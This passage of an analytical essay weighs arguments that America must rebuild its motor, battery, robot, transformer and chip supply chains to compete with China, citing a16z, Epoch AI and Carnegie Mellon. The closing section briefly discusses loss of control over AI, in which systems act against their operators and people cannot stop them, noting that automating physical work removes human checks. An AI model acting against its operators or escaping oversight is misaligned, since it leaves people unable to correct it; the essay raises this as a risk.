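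The rule gives American motor makers a reason to expand, and investors, including a16z, have noticed. But it doesn't by itself make their motors cheaper. Drone makers may even pay more for motors for a while, because they lose access to the cheapest suppliers before new ones are producing at volume.

The Pentagon is also offering to buy more. Its Drone Dominance program, announced in late 2025, planned to spend about $1 billion in four rounds. The first round was to buy 30,000 small attack drones at about $5,000 each, and the last was to buy 150,000 at about $2,300 each. That is a real market for a start-up, but 150,000 drones is only about 3% of what Ukraine planned to buy in 2025. Pentagon spending may grow quickly. According to a16z, the Pentagon requested $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group for the 2027 fiscal year, 240 times as much as the year before.

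That figure comes from *Keeping the Drone Swarm Alive*, an essay by McEntush and John Aguillard that complicates McEntush's earlier argument. They write that building an autonomous force is "straightforward" and that most programs will fail at keeping it supplied and repaired. Operating a single MQ-9, a large American drone, has required more than 180 people. They cite an estimate from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, that support makes up about 70% of a weapon's lifetime cost. In the western Pacific, an uncrewed ship that runs low on fuel might have to travel hundreds of miles to a staffed port.

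a16z's essay proposes ports and airbases where machines do the refueling and reloading, with power and storage in standard shipping containers. It also warns that commanders will hoard supposedly disposable drones if they can't get replacements quickly.

The two arguments are compatible up to a point, because a force that loses thousands of drones a month needs factories as well as ports. But if building the force is straightforward, the shortage of American motors can't be as serious as the August essay suggests. Most of the later essay's evidence is about large drones and ships, which need far more support than a quadcopter carried in a soldier's backpack. The supply of parts probably matters more for small drones, while support may well matter more for large ones.

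### Robots

China installs far more factory robots than any other country. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) counted 603,000 new industrial robots worldwide in 2025, of which 354,000 (59%) went to China, according to Popa (2026) in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*. The United States came second with nearly 38,500 and Japan third with 36,200, according to Li (2026) in *国际机器人联合会：中国蝉联全球工业机器人最大市场*. China's total partly reflects the size of its manufacturing sector. South Korea, Singapore and Germany have the most robots per factory worker, according to IFR's *New World Robotics Data by International Federation of Robotics reveal* (2026).

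Installing robots is also different from making them. Chinese brands sold 195,000 of the robots installed in China, or 55%, down from 57% the year before. Their sales grew 15%, while foreign brands' sales grew 27%. Robot arms use motors, power electronics and sensors, China is the world's largest market for robot arms, and its government has had a national robotics strategy for ten years. This is a problem for McEntush's argument, because Chinese brands should have been gaining share if a lead in parts carried over easily. Some foreign companies make robots in Chinese factories, so China may still have gained production and know-how, but the foreign brands that design the machines did not lose share.

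In humanoids, by contrast, Chinese companies have almost the whole market. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, 95% of them from Chinese companies (Koetsier, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*). Chinese customers bought about 78% of the total. (TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) reports this figure as the share that China shipped, which seems to confuse buyers with makers.) TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* reports a smaller count of 19,100 robots, with 97% from Chinese companies and more than 85% of demand in China. In 2025, the American companies Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred humanoids at most.

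These robots do little useful work so far. By IDC's count, 69% went to places such as laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centers, down from 83.8% a year earlier. Chinese companies have shown that they can build humanoids in quantity, but nobody has yet shown that factories will want that many. Their lead in demonstration models could disappear if useful robots turn out to need better hands or software.

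Chinese parts make humanoids cheaper. *Humanoid Buy #2*, from the investor newsletter Trader Joe (2026), quotes a Morgan Stanley estimate that the parts for one humanoid cost about $46,000 in 2025 with Chinese suppliers and nearly $130,000 without them. The gap is probably real, but the exact figures are unreliable. Chan gives the same $46,000 as Morgan Stanley's average *price* for a humanoid, and reports that Chinese models are at least 20% cheaper than foreign ones, a much smaller difference. Foreign makers may be buying Chinese parts too, which would partly explain why the difference in price is smaller.

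Cost also depends on the type of robot. Unitree, one of the two largest Chinese makers, sells its robots for about $25,000 on average at a gross margin of roughly 60%, according to CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026). That implies each robot costs about $10,000 to make, so Morgan Stanley must have had a larger or more capable machine in mind. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* puts the cost of parts for one humanoid at $30,000 to $150,000.

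If the threefold gap is even roughly right, an American robot maker needs Chinese parts to compete on cost and is in serious trouble without them. Its access to those parts depends on trade policy in both countries. Either Chinese export controls or an American ban like the one on drones would cut off its supply.

McKinsey also finds that suppliers aren't ready to make humanoid parts on a large scale, even where other industries have long used the underlying technology. Demand is too low to justify dedicated production lines, and without those lines the parts stay too expensive to attract more demand. Making electric cars and phones has not solved this problem for robots, although a simple version of McEntush's theory would predict that it had. It does put China in a better position to solve the problem, because companies that already make millions of motors can add a new line more easily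 than companies starting from nothing.

### An American modular middle

McEntush wants the United States to build up its own module suppliers, because start-ups that can't find a supplier make their own modules too early and lose the speed that was their main advantage. Shen (2026), in *Robot supply strategies split between US in-house tech and Chinese local ecosystem*, describes the same division in robotics, where American companies build in-house and Chinese companies buy from nearby suppliers.

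McEntush prefers joint design, in which the brand keeps control of the overall product and develops the key modules with a supplier, as Apple did with Sony on cameras. Many American electronics brands now leave both design and manufacturing to contractors such as Foxconn, so they learn little about either. He also wants to invite foreign manufacturers to the United States so that Americans can learn from them, much as China learned from Apple and Tesla. He concedes that the United States may never match Shenzhen's density of cheap suppliers, and hopes that software can link highly automated factories in different places instead.

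The first large customer will be hard to find. By McEntush's own reasoning, module makers get good because consumer brands place enormous orders, and American brands already have cheaper and better suppliers in Asia. The Pentagon's drone orders can keep a few motor makers in business, but they are far too small to improve American suppliers the way iPhone orders improved China's. Carmakers, appliance companies and grid-storage firms would also have to buy American modules, and they would pay more for them at first.

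Subsidies could cover the difference for a while, but McEntush warns that careless subsidies protect existing companies from competition and reward "presence rather than world-class performance." A factory that gets its subsidy just for being in Ohio has little reason to catch up with one in Shenzhen. Chinese companies received a great deal of public money, but they also had to survive brutal price wars with one another. The Drone Dominance program tries to create some of that pressure. Companies compete in flight tests for each round of orders, and the Pentagon plans to reduce both the price and the number of winners over time.

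## How the argument fits the AI race

McEntush's fourth premise is that a country can lead in software, including AI, and still lose industrial and military power. In his argument, AI models direct the machines, because he expects people to give instructions in ordinary language and leave the control code to AI. Computing is also a layer of the stack, because models run on chips that need electricity. Without the other layers, McEntush writes, American AI labs "can't train or serve models" (serving a model means running it for users). This claim is stronger than the premise requires, because it would mean the lead in AI is also at risk.

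### Powering a data center

Utilities send electricity over long distances at high voltage because the heat lost in a wire rises with the square of the current. At ten times the voltage, a line carries the same power with a tenth of the current and loses a hundredth as much. A large power transformer near the data center then lowers the voltage, and smaller distribution transformers lower it again. If the large transformer arrives late, the chips can't run until it is installed. Inside the building, power electronics turn alternating current into direct current, and batteries supply power in an outage until backup generators start. Converters beside each chip bring the voltage down to about one volt. A chip that uses 1,000 watts at one volt draws 1,000 amps, several times what a house can draw.

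McEntush wrote in August 2025 that the United States imports 80% of its power transformers and 50% of its distribution transformers. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie published the same estimates that month. The shortage has continued. *Electrotech Moneyball*, a 2026 Carnegie Mellon University report by Benich, Stewart and Krejsa, puts the wait for a transformer at well over a year, up from eight to ten weeks before 2020. These imports show that America makes too few transformers, but they are poor evidence of dependence on China, because Mexico and South Korea are among the largest suppliers.

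China matters more for the batteries, which will make up 28% of new American power-plant capacity in 2026, mainly because of data centers. But a cutoff would not shut down any AI models, because equipment already in place would keep working. Benich and colleagues expect the damage to build over weeks and months as new projects stalled. Developers could also replace some of the missing equipment. They already plan to meet 25 to 33% of the growth in data-center demand through 2030 with on-site generators, usually gas turbines paired with batteries, and McEntush counts gas turbines as an American strength.

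The stack limits how fast American AI can expand, which is a serious problem. Federal regulators expect the United States to add a net 96 gigawatts of generating capacity by 2028, while S&P Global expects data centers alone to need 134 gigawatts by 2030. But "can't train or serve models" is an exaggeration. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) projects that the United States will have 56 gigawatts of data-center capacity at the end of 2026, compared with a little over 24 in China.

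### Chips and models

Many analysts think McEntush is looking at the wrong layers. They believe the best chips produce the best models, which then speed up everything else, including the design of weapons and factories. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a guest in *Faster, Please!*'s *Week in Review 46*, puts computing power at the center of the competition for a similar reason. These analysts believe a lead in AI carries over to other fields, just as McEntush believes a lead in parts carries over to machines.

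The American lead in chips is very large. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied satellite photographs of one of China's biggest AI sites. They counted and measured the cooling units, worked out how much heat the buildings could shed, and used that to estimate the site's power and number of chips. Their central estimate is about 113,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. The plausible range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has around 14 times the central estimate and about eight times the top of the range.

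Production figures show a wider gap than Horinger alone does. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Because Nvidia's chips are much faster, Huawei's would provide less than 4% as much total computing power. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips beside the processor that supply it with data. American export controls limit China's access to this memory and to the machines that print the densest circuits. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

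Some Chinese projects look bigger than Horinger. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai has finished a gigawatt site that uses only Chinese chips and has switched on part of it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts Horinger at 81,000 H100-equivalents for 170 megawatts. At that ratio, a full gigawatt would hold about 480,000 H100-equivalents, which is two fifths of Colossus 2's total but more than half of what Huawei will make this year. Chip supply also constrains the $295 billion national network of data centers described in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James, 2026), because China can build and power data centers faster than it can fill them with chips.

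American policy could change this faster than Chinese factories can. In 2025 McEntush wrote that Chinese clusters were still growing because of smuggling and legal sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with American rules. That December the Trump administration agreed to allow sales of the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. Three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, according to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so that shipment would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's output for the year.

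The American lead also depends on Taiwan. McEntush warned of this when he called for an "American TSMC", referring to the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. At an event recorded in the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *The Electrotech Stack at Risk* (2026), Harry Krejsa, who co-wrote *Electrotech Moneyball*, said new American factories were reaching yields as good as Taiwan's. But Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral on the same panel, thought only four to six percent of logic-chip production would move.

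America's lead over China is much smaller in AI models than in chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that ten times the computing power gives a lead of only one to two years, because methods spread quickly between countries. That could matter a great deal if AI is improving fast, but it is less clear that it would offset a manufacturing lead that China took decades to build.

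### Why China might give its models away

McCormick and D'Amico take the American lead in models seriously and think China has found a way around it. Chinese companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download, while the leading American companies mostly keep theirs private. The usual explanation is that free models are the best way to win users when a company can't get the best chips. McCormick and D'Amico add that useful work in the physical world requires energy, intelligence and action. China is strong in energy and action, so they think it gains when intelligence becomes cheap, as a carmaker gains from cheap gasoline.

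Suppose a factory would pay $50,000 for a working robot (the numbers here are invented). If the software costs $30,000, the company that builds the body can charge at most $20,000, compared with up to $50,000 if the software is free. A country that makes most of the bodies therefore benefits from free software, even if its AI companies earn little.

They also find the American position ironic. If America's advantage is design and other skilled mental work, an AI that does this work cheaply for everyone erodes that advantage.

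The robot maker keeps the extra money only if customers can't easily buy a similar robot elsewhere. China's humanoid makers are already in a price war, so much of the gain would go to customers, some of them American. American robot makers can also download the same free models. If useful robots need the very best AI, the companies that own it can keep charging for it. The argument therefore works only if good models become widely available while good robot hardware remains scarce. China's control of magnets could help keep that hardware scarce, at least for foreign competitors.

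It also explains China's interests better than it explains anyone's motives. Most of the companies that release these models don't build robots, and they may simply want users. McEntush's argument doesn't depend on the theory about motives, because free models help Chinese manufacturers whatever the reason for releasing them.

### Robots as hard power

McEntush's colleagues at a16z, which invests in robotics, make a related case in *America Cannot Lose the Robotics Race* (Casado and Neuberger, 2025). They grant that the United States leads in language models, which they treat as a form of soft power. They call robots "the hard power part of AI" and think China is pulling far ahead in them. China had more than five times as many factory robots in operation as the United States in 2024, according to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*.

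They add a mechanism, data, that McEntush mentions only briefly. Language models learned from internet text, but no comparable record exists of how it feels to push a cable into a socket. Robots have to collect much of that data by working. More robots produce more and better data, which makes robots more useful and so increases sales. If this is right, a country could turn a lead in hardware into a lead in the AI that runs it.

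Their best example of the hardware is the harmonic reducer, a gear for robot joints. Electric motors work best at high speed, while a robot's elbow has to move slowly and forcefully. The reducer has a thin, flexible toothed cup inside a rigid ring that has two more teeth than the cup. An oval plug turns inside the cup and presses it against the ring at two points. If the cup has 200 teeth, each full turn of the plug moves the cup back by two teeth, so the motor turns 100 times for one turn of the joint. Errors of a few thousandths of a millimeter ruin the motion.

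Casado and Neuberger say that two firms, one Japanese and one German, hold 95% of the world market, and that a Chinese company, Green Harmonic, has over 30% of the Chinese market at prices 30 to 50% lower. These figures can hardly both be true, since China installs more than half of the world's new factory robots. The 95% figure is probably out of date, which if anything helps their case.

The data argument is weaker than the hardware argument. A welding arm that repeats one programmed movement a million times produces very little data useful for training a general-purpose robot, and most humanoids are still demonstration models. The number of robots will start to matter once they do varied, useful work and their makers can collect the data. Neither country has reached that point on a large scale.

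The general worry also has support outside a16z. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026), from the American research firm Rhodium Group, argues that China's hold on magnets and batteries could disrupt American ambitions in industrial robots, humanoids and self-driving vehicles. This claim is close to McEntush's fourth premise and more careful than his line about training models, because it concerns AI inside machines.

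### When factories build their own workers

Physical capacity would matter even more if AI could do most mental work. Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a country that doubled its factories today would have no one to staff the new ones, because nobody can manufacture workers. Countries therefore consume about four fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest replacing worn-out equipment. An AI that could do any remote job could also control a robot, so factories could build the robots that staff the next factories. A $30,000 robot that replaced $30-an-hour labor around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks.

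Binder estimated the speed from American government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He calculated the fastest rate at which all of them could grow together if the economy reinvested its output. He found that the economy would double about once a year, or every 20 months if people consumed half of the output. Growth would be slower at first because the machines that make machines are scarce. Electricity generation, for example, would take about four years to double the first time.

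In that world, everything else grows from existing factories, power plants and motor lines. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by two researchers at the think tank Forethought, discusses whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to build human-level AI and still win the race to industrial dominance. This possibility is a more extreme form of McEntush's fourth premise, although he never assumes that AI will do nearly all mental work.

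An invented example shows how this view differs from the view that chips and models decide the race. Suppose China's industrial base is three times America's. If both double every year, China's stays three times as large. If better AI lets the American base double every nine months instead, then after *t* years America has 2^(*t*/0.75) units and China has 3 × 2^*t*. The two are equal when *t* = 3 × log₂3, or about 4.8 years, when the American base is 81 times its original size.

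| American doubling time | Years to catch up if China doubles yearly |
|---|---|
| 12 months | Never |
| 11 months | 17.4 |
| 9 months | 4.8 |
| 6 months | 1.6 |

These numbers show how much depends on whether better AI can raise the growth rate by a third or more and keep it there for years, but they aren't forecasts.

Binder's model gives some reason to doubt it. The growth rate in it depends on how quickly machines can make more machines, and he assumes no new technology. Once both countries had AI good enough to run a factory, better AI would add little. But he also expects production methods to improve once engineers stop designing factories around human workers, and the country with better AI might find those improvements first. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers the possibility that growth keeps accelerating, so that an early lead widens, but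 treats as fairly convincing the objection that countries which fall behind can copy the leader's technology.

America could also catch up by starting earlier. If output doubled every year, a head start of 1.6 years would cancel a threefold disadvantage, provided China's base did not grow during that time. That is within Astral Codex Ten's estimate of one to two years for the American lead in computing power. But the head start would come while growth was still slow. If output initially took four years to double, it would grow only about 1.3-fold in 1.6 years.

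McEntush's premise is strongest if AI spreads easily, because then both countries have similar models and the one with more factories stays ahead. It is much weaker if one country can keep a large AI advantage. The quick arrival of good Chinese models suggests that AI spreads faster than skill in making batteries and magnets, which supports his premise. However, a prolonged chip shortage could still leave China unable to run its good models across its factories.

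### Buying from China to catch up

Benich and colleagues agree with McEntush about the shared industrial base but worry that Washington could respond by banning Chinese equipment before anyone else can supply it. They think the United States would then build fewer power plants and data centers, and that this "self-inflicted paralysis" could do more harm than policymakers expect. Krejsa told an audience at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies that the country would have to buy some things from China to catch up with it.

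They propose instead to sort parts by how much damage each could do. A battery's management system has software and a network connection, so an attacker could use it to disrupt the grid within minutes. They want tight domestic control over that part. The cells can't receive commands, so utilities could keep buying them from China. When Russian hackers attacked more than thirty energy facilities in Poland in December 2025, they targeted the control equipment and left the generating hardware alone.

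McEntush doubts tariffs and bans because Chinese goods keep arriving through other countries. Benich and her co-authors have nearly the opposite fear, that bans would work and leave American builders without parts. Both could be right about different products, since a factory that packs battery cells can move to another country more easily than a whole supply chain for magnets. They also agree on much of the remedy, including guaranteed demand and production in allied countries.

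McEntush and the Carnegie Mellon report differ most over parts without software. McEntush wants a major Western maker of battery cells, while the report would put cells in the category with the loosest rules. He has a good reply, which is that a shortage of magnets, about as simple as a component can be, stopped car factories in 2025. Benich and colleagues partly accept this. They call dependence on China for such inputs an intolerable long-term risk and list motors among the technologies that most deserve public investment, but they expect the change to take a decade. Their order of priorities seems better for data centers, where delay is harmful and a supply cutoff would take effect slowly, but a decade may be too long to wait for drone motors in wartime.

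### The language of a race

Other critics object to treating AI as a race at all. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, that talk of a US–China race to superintelligence went beyond the evidence about China's aims. Such talk can also help cause a race. If each government believes the other will skip safety tests, each has a reason to skip its own, and an agreement that would benefit both starts to look like surrender.

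This criticism applies less directly to McEntush than to people who want to build superintelligence first, because most of what he recommends is industrial policy. A country can open a magnet factory without weakening its safety tests, and it might find negotiating easier if it were less afraid of a supply cutoff. People can also believe in a race without giving up on safety. Astral Codex Ten accepts that there is a competition, but argues that America's lead in computing power is large enough that it could adopt safety rules without falling behind.

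In his two essays, McEntush treats falling behind China as the danger. He doesn't discuss loss of control over AI, in which systems act against their operators' wishes and people can't stop them. When he writes that America is "not truly in control of its future", he means control relative to China.

The omission matters because AI systems today depend on people for almost all physical work, which gives people a chance to notice a problem and refuse to help. McEntush wants software to command motors directly, in factories and in weapons, and every step in that direction removes some of those people. Binder raises the political risk that a government which no longer needs workers or soldiers has less reason to listen to its citizens. Neither risk means that the United States should leave these industries to China, since Chinese machines would carry the same risks. But a country could rebuild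 all the industries McEntush wants and still be unable to control the AI systems that run them.
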